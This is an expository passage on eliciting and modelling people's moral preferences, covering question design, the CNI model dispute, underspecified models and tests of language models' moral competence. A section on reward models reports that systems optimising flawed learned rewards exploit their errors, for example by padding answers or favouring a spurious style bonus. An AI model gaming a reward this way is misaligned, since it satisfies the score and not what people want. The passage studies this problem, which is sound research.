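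Pairs that set features against each other can separate these rules. Suppose dependents matter most to someone, and patient A has more dependents, while patient B would gain more years and has waited longer. The person would choose B if they count features, A if they go by the most important feature, and either one if they use a weighted sum. The researcher can then vary the gap in years to see when the answer changes. If the person chooses a patient with one more dependent over a patient who would gain one more year of life, but not over one who would gain two more, a dependent is worth between one and two years to them.

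Pairs like these can greatly reduce the number of choices needed. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.95, it took about 1,200 ordinary choices to favour equal weights over a years-only weighting by 20 to 1. About 25 choices would provide the same evidence if one patient in each pair were one unit ahead on years gained and one unit behind on youth. For these pairs, equal weights predict an even split, while the years-only weighting predicts that the patient with more years to gain will be chosen 73% of the time. Each such choice adds about fifty times as much curvature as an ordinary choice in the direction where the loss was almost flat.

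A factorial design combines every value of each feature with every value of the others, which makes the features uncorrelated. Freedman and colleagues used a small one, with eight kidney patients who varied in three features. Of the 28 possible pairs, 12 differ in one feature, 12 in two and 4 in all three. In nine of the pairs, some features favor one patient and others favor the other. But the design couldn't separate youth from years gained, because a factorial design removes correlations only between the features it includes.

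Factorial designs also show whether one feature changes the importance of another. The Moral Machine follow-up experiments tested this by adding an adult to each side. For the kidney participant P4, a researcher could ask about pairs of patients who differ only in years gained, where both patients have dependents in half the pairs and neither does in the rest. Suppose that when both have dependents, a logistic model predicts an 80% chance that P4 chooses the patient with more to gain, while the two-stage model predicts indifference. If the two-stage model is right, the answers to about 13 questions of this kind would favour it by 20 to 1 on average.

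### Choosing the next question

Nobody can answer every question in a large factorial design, so researchers need a rule for choosing questions. A simple one is to ask about the pair on which the surviving models disagree most. A more exact rule is to maximise the expected information gain. If M equally credible models give probabilities p₁ to p_M that the person will choose patient A, and p̄ is their average, then

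gain = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely. The first term is the researcher's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the researcher knew which model was right. The difference is how much the researcher can expect to learn from the answer about which model is right.

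For simplicity, suppose the person misapplies their rule 10% of the time, whichever rule it is. The table gives the probability that they choose the patient with more to gain (or, in the last row, either patient).

| Pair | Model G | Model Y | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The older patient gains more | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Same age, one gains more | 90% | 50% | 0.15 |
| The younger patient gains more | 90% | 90% | 0 |
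| Same age, same gain | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An unpredictable answer isn't always informative. In the last row, both models predict a 50% chance of each choice, so the result cannot favour either model.

In a conflict case, where the older patient gains more, each answer favours one model over the other by 9 to 1. If the person decides by years gained, nine answers in ten favour Model G and one favours Model Y. Each question therefore adds an average of 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or 1.76, to the log odds in favour of Model G. Four questions add 7.03, which corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1. Only 2% of randomly drawn pairs are conflict cases, so getting four would take about 200 questions.

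The result will vary from person to person. Someone who decides by years gained has a 66% chance of choosing the patient with more to gain all four times, which gives odds of 6,561 to 1. They have a 29% chance of doing so three times, which gives odds of 81 to 1, and a 5% chance of splitting evenly, which gives no evidence. If the younger patient gained more in every real pair, four invented conflict cases would work just as well.

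*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applied the information-gain rule to teaching robots. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The demonstrations then misrepresent how much distance from people matters. The researchers used an existing method to find such neglected features. They discarded what the demonstrations implied about those features, kept what they showed about the others, and assumed that irrelevant objects had weights near zero. Maximising information gain then favoured pairs of movements that differed in the neglected features.

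In simulations, this approach scored 13% higher on average after five questions than a standard version that took the demonstrations at face value. In the best case, it scored 30.8% higher after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the learned reward also improved when the robot's questions included a note on which feature to focus on. The researchers had told participants what the robot should achieve, so the study tested whether the method could recover assigned goals, not people's own values.

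In simulations with a single neglected feature, the notes helped at first, but performance then declined because people who focus on one feature reveal nothing about its importance relative to the others. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature. In a moral survey, a note saying "please focus on age" could cause the same problem and also suggest that age ought to matter.

### When the list of models is wrong

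The rules for choosing questions are based only on the models on the researcher's list. Suppose the person actually decides by dependents, and dependents vary at random across the four conflict cases. Each answer is then equally likely to favour Model G or Model Y. There is a five-in-eight chance that the four answers will favour one of these wrong models over the other by at least 81 to 1. More questions would reveal the mistake, because both models predict a 90–10 split and the answers would be close to 50–50. But a researcher who looked only at the odds between the two models would miss it.

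*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem using simulated people. It compared random questions with two kinds of active learning, in which earlier answers determine the next question. One method asked about the pair on which the current model was closest to undecided, and the other maximised information gain. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers always fitted linear models.

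When some people decided by a small decision tree, neither method did much better than random questions. With many features, information gain was marginally better after 30 questions, but with few features both methods did about as well as random questions or worse. The advantage also shrank as people used more features that the survey had left out. Active learning still helped when people used only a few combinations of features, so it can help even if the assumed class of models isn't exactly right.

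Changes of mind caused a similar problem, because the methods choose questions based on earlier answers that no longer apply. With ten features, when people changed their minds after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. Maximising information gain still helped when people had fixed weights but gave noisy answers, although it made little difference at almost any level of noise when the weights themselves varied from question to question.

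Boerstler and colleagues' repeated kidney sessions are compatible with either kind of noise, so these simulations don't show how well active learning would work on real moral choices. Including some random questions in the survey is a sensible precaution, because they provide a test set that doesn't depend on the assumed models and may show that none of those models fits.

### One answer with several causes

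Psychologists have also designed cases to find out why people give "utilitarian" answers. In a well-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop it. Psychologists call it utilitarian to approve of pushing him and deontological to refuse. People with more psychopathic traits are more likely to approve. Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that such people probably don't care more about the five. It seems more likely that they care less about harming the man.

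Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, separated these causes by a method called process dissociation. They added congruent dilemmas, in which the harmful act also has worse consequences, so both considerations count against it. In the model, U is the probability that a person decides by consequences. If they don't, D is the probability that they decide by the norm against harm. Otherwise they accept the harm. This gives

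P(reject harm, conflict) = (1 − U)D

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives U, which can then be used to find D. Suppose two groups both reject harm in 40% of conflict dilemmas, but the first rejects it in 90% of congruent dilemmas and the second in 60%. Then U is 0.5 and D is 0.8 in the first group, while U is 0.2 and D is 0.5 in the second. The second group pays less attention to both considerations, which conflict dilemmas alone could not have shown.

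Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting mental task reduced U but not D, and that encouraging empathy raised D but not U. In conflict dilemmas, either change would make people reject harm more often, so a researcher who used only those dilemmas would see the same effect from both.

A general preference for inaction is a third possible cause, because people can usually reject harm by doing nothing. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, therefore varied whether a norm forbids the act or requires it. Their CNI model has three parameters. C is the probability of deciding by consequences, N is the probability of deciding by the norm if consequences don't settle the choice, and I is the probability of not acting if neither settles it. In one set of cases, a hospital director must decide how to treat a student with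 a contagious virus. In the table, R stands for (1 − C)(1 − N)I.

| Proposed act | The virus causes | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Probability of not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a medicine that stops the spread but kills her | deaths | acting | not acting | (1 − C)N + R |
| Give the same medicine | cramps | not acting | not acting | C + (1 − C)N + R |
| Take her out of quarantine to save her life | cramps | acting | acting | R |
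| Take her out of quarantine to save her life | deaths | not acting | acting | C + R |

Suppose people refuse to act 56%, 86%, 21% and 51% of the time in these four cases. Only the consequences change between the first and second rows, so the difference gives C = 0.30. The difference between the third and fourth rows is also 0.30, which is a check on the model. The difference between the first and third rows is (1 − C)N = 0.35, so N is 0.50. The third row's 21% is (1 − C)(1 − N)I, so I is 0.60.

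Varying one factor at a time can change how researchers explain a difference between groups. In traditional dilemmas, men give more utilitarian answers than women. When Gawronski and Ng combined the studies that used the CNI model, they found that women were more sensitive to norms and more inclined not to act, but they found no significant difference in sensitivity to consequences. Men's more utilitarian answers therefore may not mean that they care more about the greater good.

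The estimates are less reliable for individuals. The original set has 24 dilemmas, six of each type, so one person's C could have a standard error of about 0.2. According to *CAN Algorithm*, the original researchers considered individual estimates from so few dilemmas unreliable. Gawronski and Ng report that people's C and N scores correlated above 0.8 with their scores a month later, but that the correlation for I was only 0.41.

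### The dispute over the CNI model

In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) objected that a reluctance to act may itself be a moral principle. Someone who follows the rule "first, do no harm" will often refuse to act, and calling that refusal a mere bias misses their reason. They also argued that the designed cases change more than one thing. Killing a patient breaks a stronger norm than failing to stop another surgeon from killing one. Stopping a colleague can also undermine lines of authority or provoke retaliation.

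Baron and Goodwin's main evidence concerned congruent cases, where norms and consequences should favour the same answer. In one of the original studies, about 30% of people gave the opposite answer, which the CNI model attributes to a general preference for acting or not acting. Baron and Goodwin suspected that many of these people had understood the cases differently. They gave 100 people five sets of cases, including two of the original sets, and asked which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either one. In the two original sets, 26–40% of answers went against both norms and consequences as the researchers had classified them, but only 4–9% did by the participants' own classifications. Some participants had imagined solutions that the case didn't mention, such as flying in specialists to treat the student.

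This is good evidence that people often didn't accept the cases as written, but the 4–9% figure may be too low. People answered the questions about outcomes and rules after choosing, and may have adjusted those answers to support their choice. Baron and Goodwin acknowledge this possibility.

In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) replied that the parameters describe patterns of answers, not mental processes. They agreed that a preference for inaction can be deontological and that some of their labels were misleading. In their view, unequal norms are not a flaw in the method. If people follow prohibitions more than duties to help, this will show up as a preference for inaction. They presented further data in which the model gave consistent results across sets of dilemmas.

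The reply supports using the model to summarize how answers change from case to case, but it weakens the model as evidence about people's reasons. A high N means people answered differently when the case changed from causing harm to preventing it, which they could have done for several reasons. Someone might refuse to kill the student because they think killing is wrong, or because they fear what would happen to a hospital that killed its patients.

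In a further response, Baron and Goodwin (2021) accepted that the model fits well but argued that its parameter estimates could still be wrong. They described a cleaner design in which a health provider can either give everyone a screening test that saves 1,000 lives or give a random half of its members a better test that saves 1,100. The first option follows the norm of equal treatment, while the second saves more lives. Researchers can make either option the existing plan, so they can switch which one requires action without changing the norm. In an experiment with cases like this, answers that went against both the norm and the consequences largely disappeared.

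Without such answers, the CNI model can't estimate I. Suppose half the people choose equal treatment in the conflict cases and nobody gives a perverse answer in the congruent ones. The model then gives C = 0.5 and N = 1, although half the people went against the norm. N is 1 because the model applies C first, then applies N only to people whose answers weren't already determined by consequences. If the model applied N first, the same answers would give N = 0.5 and C = 1.

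The two orders fit any set of answers exactly equally well. In the student example, putting consequences first gives C = 0.30 and N = 0.50, which makes norms look more influential. Putting norms first gives N = 0.35 and C = 0.46, which reverses the ranking, but both versions predict the same four percentages. Baron and Goodwin say that the order hasn't changed the conclusions of most studies so far, which mainly compare groups or conditions. The order matters more for judging whether norms or consequences have more influence on a particular person.

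### Changing the setting

Researchers can also keep the options the same and change what follows from them. In the lying example, they could change q, the share of lies that come to light. If a day of distrust costs k, so that lying itself is worth k − 0.7, the probability of telling the truth is

P(truth) = σ(0.7 − k(1 − q)).

At q = 1, honesty is 67% whatever the value of k, so we can't estimate k from any amount of data at that setting alone. Suppose honesty falls to 60% when half of all lies come to light (q = 0.5). Since σ(0.405) = 0.60, we have 0.7 − 0.5k = 0.405, so k is 0.59. The person therefore dislikes distrust by 0.59 and lying itself by 0.7 − 0.59 = 0.11.

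Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the general result. If people choose by the three equations given earlier, two sufficiently different settings determine the reward function up to a constant. The settings may differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both. To see what "sufficiently different" means, recall that adding β·E[h(s')] − h(s) to the reward has no effect on behaviour in the first setting. A change to the reward goes unnoticed in both settings only if it also has this form in the second, with some other function g:

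β₁·E₁[h(s')] − h(s) = β₂·E₂[g(s')] − g(s), for every state s and action a.

If this is possible only when h or g is the same in every state, the change is only a constant and the tie is broken. With 100 states and three actions, there are 300 equations and 200 unknowns, so most pairs of settings will break the tie. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this.

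Settings that differ only slightly work in theory but require far more data. Suppose k is 1 and the researcher wants to estimate it with a standard error of 0.5. If the share of lies that come to light drops from 100% to 50%, about 140 choices in each setting are enough. If it drops only to 95%, honesty changes by about one percentage point, and the same precision requires about 14,000 choices in each setting. Cao and colleagues also note that, in their general result, small errors in the estimated behaviour can become large errors in the reward.

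The discount factor can play the same role as detection. In the lying example, counting tomorrow half as much has the same effect on the total value of a lie as halving the chance of distrust. But a researcher can't easily change how much someone cares about tomorrow, and comparing a patient person with an impatient one requires assuming that they otherwise value the same things. Assuming the wrong discount factor is also risky. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that reward functions tied under one discount factor can rank policies differently under another.

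The method assumes that the person's values stay the same when the setting changes. If someone thinks a lie that nobody could discover is especially sneaky, their aversion to lying itself will depend on q, and the calculation will give the wrong k. The method also assumes that the person knows the new detection rate and still tends to choose what they value more.

### Adding a third option

The logistic model implies that adding a third option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the other two, as in the earlier example of truth, silence and lies. *Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024) tested this in moral decisions by adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others.

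Hao and Lewis started with gambles from an earlier experiment. In one example, A is a 40% chance of $25 and B is a 30% chance of $33. Adding a decoy that is clearly worse than A, a 40% chance of $22, makes people more likely to choose A. A decoy slightly worse than B makes people more likely to choose B. They then used the same probabilities and values to describe rescue plans after a disaster, and the choices followed nearly the same pattern.

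Each person saw both versions of a choice, so the results show reversals within individuals. Every choice had three options, so a change in the number of options couldn't explain the effect. Later experiments used other moral scenarios, including some whose features weren't numerical or had no agreed ranking. The effect also appeared in these experiments but varied in strength, partly because people disagreed about which features were better.

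Researchers can compare the size of such an effect with the weights in a model. If moving the decoy raised A's share of the choices between A and B from 45% to 55%, A's lead would rise by 0.4, as much as one dependent adds in the first kidney example. A researcher who always used the same decoy would build this shift into the weights and might mistake it for a reason.

The other options sometimes give people a good reason to choose differently, as they did for the polite guest once the largest piece of cake had gone. But it is hard to see how an inferior rescue plan could be a reason to prefer one good plan to another. If the person agrees that the inferior plan shouldn't matter, an AI system that copied their choices would copy an influence they reject. Asking them could help to settle this, because their choices alone can't show which influences they endorse.

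### What a designed case can't control

A designed case may separate features that people expect to go together. If a 30-year-old patient would gain only 5 years, participants may assume that the patient has another serious illness, or may not believe the estimate. Someone who decides by years gained but assumes the true figure is 20 will choose the younger patient and appear to follow Model Y. Explaining the unusual combination can help, but the explanation may introduce a new consideration, such as whether the patient could have prevented an illness.

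Most designed cases are also hypothetical. Survey answers don't determine who receives a kidney, and people who say what they would do if lies were never discovered are only predicting their own behaviour. A survey may also encourage more reflection than people's usual decisions do, and the title of *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* indicates that such reflection can change moral judgements. Studying changes in real conditions avoids some of these problems. Rawat and Rust note that if past policies have varied enough, researchers can make some predictions about new ones without inferring people's preferences. But several conditions often change at once, and researchers can't ethically allocate kidneys at random to see how doctors react.

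Finally, researchers can deliberately vary only what they have thought of. Suppose they always put the patient with more to gain on the right of the screen. Someone who favours the option on the right, as the shoppers did with stockings, would seem to follow Model G perfectly. Placing the patients at random would prevent this mistake even if nobody suspected that position mattered. But the person's answers would then look random, and the researchers would find the cause only if they had recorded each patient's position and thought to check it.

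## Evidence from unfamiliar cases

Fitted models can help researchers find features of a case that no one thought to vary. Two models may make the same predictions for every case in a survey only because the survey never tested the feature that separates them, and then make different predictions for the first case that does. Machine learning researchers call a case of a kind missing from the original data an out-of-distribution probe.

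### Beyond the range of the data

The simplest kind of unfamiliar case gives a feature from the survey a value that the survey never used. In Boerstler and colleagues' first kidney study, patients had zero, one or two dependents. Suppose Model L gives every dependent a weight of 0.4, while Model S does the same for the first two and ignores any others. The two models make the same predictions for every pair of patients that the survey could contain.

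Suppose patient A has six dependents, and patient B has none but would gain five more years of life than A. Each extra year has a weight of 0.3. Under Model L, A's lead is 6 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the probability of choosing A is 71%. Under Model S, the lead is 2 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.7, so the probability is 33%.

Familiar values can also occur in a new combination. Suppose the survey includes heavy drinkers and people with criminal records, but nobody who is both. One model subtracts 1.0 for drinking and 0.8 for a record, for a total of 1.8 when a patient has both. Another subtracts only the larger penalty. If a patient with both would gain five more years than a patient with neither, the patient with both has a 43% chance of being chosen under the first model and a 62% chance under the second.

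New kinds of situation are harder, because someone must first decide how to describe them. For example, the fitted weights don't determine whether a pregnant patient has a dependent, so a formula makes no prediction until a researcher translates the situation into the old features. A language model accepts any description in words and always produces an answer, but nobody can see how it made the translation.

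A model's form strongly affects how it extends a pattern beyond the data. Linear models continue in a straight line, so a researcher who compares only linear models may find that their predictions for six dependents all agree only because none of the models can represent an effect that levels off.

### A hundred copies of one network

Even neural networks with the same form and the same training data can extend what they learned to unfamiliar cases in different ways. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the final part, which turns the network's output into a judgement.

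On new examples from the same source, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, pairs of copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to defeat a shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This often gives the right answer, but it fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. These differences had barely shown up in a test on familiar examples.

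Most of the other unfamiliar examples didn't reveal them either. The copies performed fairly consistently on five of the test set's six main categories. A researcher who had tried only those five might have concluded that the copies had all learned much the same thing, because a probe separates tied models only if it tests something they do differently.

Chance alone doesn't explain the gap between the best and worst copies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the same networks by their position on the loss surface and got essentially the same groups as they would from scores on the overlap examples. Networks that made some use of syntax were in a different valley of the loss from those that relied on shared words. The logistic models discussed earlier have no such separate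 valleys, because any mixture of two well-fitting weightings also fits well.

D'Amour and colleagues, whose image classifiers diverged on pixelated pictures, named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. The term describes the procedure that picks a model from the Rashomon set, not the set itself. If the pick depends on the order of the training examples, then how the chosen model treats unfamiliar cases is partly due to chance, and so is what a developer reports about it.

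### Reward models that agree on the benchmark

Developers routinely use reward models on unfamiliar cases. They fit a reward model to comparisons of existing answers, then train an AI system to produce answers that score highly, and this training changes the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons could give very different scores to the answers of a system trained this way. Tien and colleagues found that a learned reward could predict preferences well and still lead to bad behaviour when a simulated agent maximised it, because the reward depended on features that only correlated with what people wanted.

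Combining several reward models helps only where they make different mistakes. Oprea and Bâra (2026) review this research in *Preference learning in shades of gray* and conclude that such ensembles handle unfamiliar inputs better but still have blind spots that a system can exploit.

Their own experiment shows why better prediction may not solve the problem. They fitted ten language models to a public set of preferences between chatbot answers. Using only the text, no model reached 0.74 on a measure of how well its scores separated preferred from rejected answers, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Adding four features, including the answer's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84. But length might predict preferences because people like long answers or because good answers tend to need more words. The two explanations imply different scores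 once a system starts padding its answers.

Reward models can also reverse their ranking of two answers when only the wording changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines preference instability as a reversal in which the content of both answers and people's preference between them stay the same. One way to look for such reversals is to repeatedly replace the words that most affect a score with synonyms until the ranking flips. A flip shows that such a rewording exists, but not how often the reward model would fail on ordinary text.

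Another method adds a warning to the better answer ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and a reassurance to the worse one. In one example, this made a reward model give a higher score to the answer with the wrong date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. This test is less conclusive, because a reader who didn't know the right date might reasonably take the warning into account.

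High agreement with people can also hide a reward model's failure to give equally good answers similar scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best reward models agree with human annotators on 94% of comparisons in one standard benchmark and 84% in its successor. These benchmarks are mostly built on the assumption that one answer is better than the others. For the question "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", a leading reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year. Even if scores within three points count as ties, the model tied only a quarter of the pairs of equally good answers.

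A simplified version of their mathematics shows how this can happen without hurting the benchmark score. Let the true quality of an answer be a whole number u, and let the reward model's score be

r = u + e, where e lies between −½ and ½.

A better answer always scores higher, because differences in e are always smaller than one step in quality, but equally good answers almost never get the same score. Suppose e is uniformly distributed over its range and scores less than ε apart count as tied. The model then correctly separates answers one step apart with probability 1 − ε²/2, and correctly treats equally good answers as tied with probability ε(2 − ε). With ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 99.5% and 19%.

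Suppose two reward models have the same u but unrelated values of e. A benchmark can't distinguish them if it always compares a better answer with a worse one, but they rank equally good answers in opposite orders half the time. If u measured how morally acceptable advice was, one model might favour advice that sounded stern and the other advice that sounded gentle when both were equally acceptable.

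### Why optimisation finds the disagreements

A system that maximises a score tends to select unfamiliar cases. It chooses options for their high scores, and an option often scores highly because one of its features is extreme.

Suppose a hospital has a waiting list of patients who would all gain the same number of years. One per cent of patients have six dependents, and the rest have two or fewer. Models L and S give the same score to every patient with two or fewer. For six dependents, Model L gives 2.4 points, while Model S gives 0.8, the same as for two. A system that picks the highest-scoring patient under Model L will therefore choose someone with six dependents whenever the list includes one. That happens 63% of the time with a list of 100 patients and more than 99% of the time with a list of 500. So when the list is long, the system nearly always selects a patient whom the two models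 score differently.

A system that writes text or plans actions can create its own options, so it effectively chooses from an almost unlimited list. In the formula r = u + e, once a system gives only answers of the highest quality u, it can raise its score r further only by raising e. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that e depends on the answer in a regular way, rather than averaging out like random noise, so a system can learn to increase it.

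One test used a reward that combined following instructions with a spurious bonus for style. A system trained on the raw scores improved its style and became worse at following instructions. Sorting the scores into groups, and giving every answer in a group the same reward, largely prevented this. But grouping treats small differences in score as errors, so it could discard a person's slight but genuine moral preference between two acceptable options.

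### Searching for disagreements

Researchers can put the same kind of search to use before anyone builds a system on a model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit several models to the same choices and keep those that predict about equally well. They should differ in form, not just in their random starting values.
2. Generate many cases outside the original survey, with wider ranges, new combinations and new circumstances. Remove any that participants couldn't take seriously.
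3. Rank the cases by how much the models' predictions differ. Keep the highest-ranked ones and add a few chosen at random.
4. Ask the people whose choices the models describe about these cases, more than once and in different words.
5. Discard the models that the answers make very unlikely, refit the others to the old and new choices together, and start again.

For Models L and S, the search would soon produce pairs like the one with six dependents. About ten answers to such questions would favour the correct model by 20 to 1 on average. Reaching the same odds for the two models of drinking and crime would take nearly 40 answers, because their predictions are closer together. The ranking in step 3 can use the formula for information gain from the previous section. Oprea and Bâra describe a similar approach for reward models.

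A model that survives testing on unfamiliar cases has only been shown to be better than its rivals. The most accurate copy of BERT still got a third of the swapped sentences wrong, so discarding the other 99 copies would not have left a model that understood those sentences. All 100 copies also gave the wrong answer to the same 526 familiar examples. Some of these may have been mislabeled, but a search for cases where the copies disagreed would have missed all of them. Starting with models of different forms makes shared mistakes less likely.

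If researchers pick the best of 100 models by how well they predict a person's answers to 20 new cases, the chosen model's score on those cases will be partly luck. Researchers therefore need to test it on another set of cases, preferably of a somewhat different kind, to see whether it has captured the person's rule.

The search tends to find absurd cases. A patient with 30 dependents separates Models L and S even better than one with six, but participants may wonder why the patient has so many. Without the filter in step 2, the search picks whichever cases are most extreme by its own measure, the same fault as in a system that maximises a flawed score.

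### Testing language models with new moral questions

Similar tests could help show whether a language model responds to moral reasons or only reproduces what people have written about them. Both kinds of model might give the same good answers to familiar questions. This is called the facsimile problem. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) define "moral competence" as the capacity to identify, understand and respond to moral reasons for action. They describe the conclusions of recent research on it as broadly pessimistic.

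In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues proposed tests for moral competence. In UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May, one of the researchers, distinguishes moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations).

Haas and colleagues want adversarial questions that no model could have seen in training and that make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear. One of their questions involves a bizarre family relationship created by artificial insemination. They would also repeat each question in different words and formats. In earlier research, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply.

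Other tests would change one detail at a time. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party. Whether the deception happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer for the party but not for the day. These tests can provide positive evidence of competence, whereas adversarial questions can mainly expose imitation. Researchers would need to make many such changes, because a model could have learned about surprise parties from other people's examples too.

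Researchers have rarely tested models in this way. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviews 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Sixty-six used a fixed set of cases that may be in newer models' training data, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference answer. Researchers asked for justifications in 33 papers, but none of the papers investigated whether a justification was the real basis for the verdict. In almost every paper, the researchers picked out the morally relevant facts for the model, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work and then testing the model on the rest.

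In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), members of the public compared answers from six language models and from lay people. On 12 published cases, no model did worse than the lay people on any of five measures. On 12 new cases that included irrelevant details, three of the six models did worse than the lay people at identifying what mattered morally. Scores fitted to the comparisons imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be judged better than lay people on this measure 53% of the time for the published cases, but only 41% for the new ones.

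The new cases' unfamiliarity, extra detail or choice of topics could explain the drop. The judges also differed, with most living in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. For each case, the researchers had chosen the best of several human answers, which made the comparison harder for the models. Even so, a developer who had seen only the first experiment would have had no warning of the second result.

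Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered familiar cases in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 short descriptions of behaviour from earlier studies and replaced a few words to change the meaning. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". Altogether, 374 people rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both.

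| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

On the original descriptions, every model's ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher with people's average ratings. On the altered ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 for Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. The models had been almost interchangeable on the original descriptions, but they differed in which ratings they changed when the descriptions were altered.

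All four models are now far behind the best ones, which may no longer make these mistakes. The experiment still illustrates that a near-perfect correlation on familiar cases can reveal very little about the rule that produced it.

### When people have no settled answer

Anyone who knows English can tell whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", so McCoy and colleagues had a fixed standard for judging their networks. An unfamiliar moral case may have no such standard. A model of a particular person has to be judged against that person's own answer, and they may never have thought about anything similar.

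People in Schröder and colleagues' study disagreed more about the altered behaviours than the original ones. Ratings were more spread out for 28 of the 30, and the average standard deviation rose from about 1.6 points to 2.2. This doesn't prove that anyone was unsure, because people can disagree firmly. The original ratings were also mostly near the ends of the scale, which leaves less room for disagreement. Some participants may have missed a changed word. Helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, instead of across it, still had an average rating of 1.76. Only asking the same people again would show whether their answers were stable.

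Unstable answers can make one of the tied models seem much better supported than the others. Suppose someone has no view about patients with six dependents and in effect tosses a coin each time. There is then a 23% chance that ten answers to questions like the earlier one will favour one model, L or S, by at least 20 to 1. Researchers can detect this by repeating questions on different days, as in the kidney studies, or by letting people say they are undecided.

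Even consistent answers may not reveal the reasons for a person's earlier choices. A person who hesitates over the first patient with six dependents may settle on a rule, such as "after two it makes no difference", and then apply it to every later question. Model S will predict those answers well. But if the person adopted the rule during the survey, it can't have been a reason for their earlier choices, which both models predict equally well. A different first question might have led the same person to adopt a rule that fits Model L.

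Using other people's judgements as the standard raises a similar problem. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so a majority verdict isn't a correct answer, and different ways of combining verdicts give different results. Relying on experts may not solve the problem either. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, judges rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than lay people's, which could mean that the philosophers reasoned no better or that the judges couldn't recognise better reasoning.

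Snoswell and colleagues would therefore ask whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range and rest on adequate reasons, it should treat morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. This standard can rule out a model that classifies shaving an elder who wants a shave as wrong, but it can't be used to choose between Models L and S, since a reasonable person could hold either view about a patient's third dependent.

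## Acting when several models remain

A researcher can leave open whether a patient's third dependent matters, but a hospital has to give the kidney to someone. If Models L and S, or G and Y, both still fit all the available evidence, the hospital needs a rule for choosing a recipient when both models remain.

### Choosing one model

When models are nearly tied, the usual practice of using the one that scored highest leaves the choice largely to luck. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of four neural networks on each of five sets of medical images. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Those that did well on one set of held-back images often did worse on another. The copies of one network gave conflicting answers for 1.2% of blood cell images, while the copies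 of another did so for 50% of breast scans.

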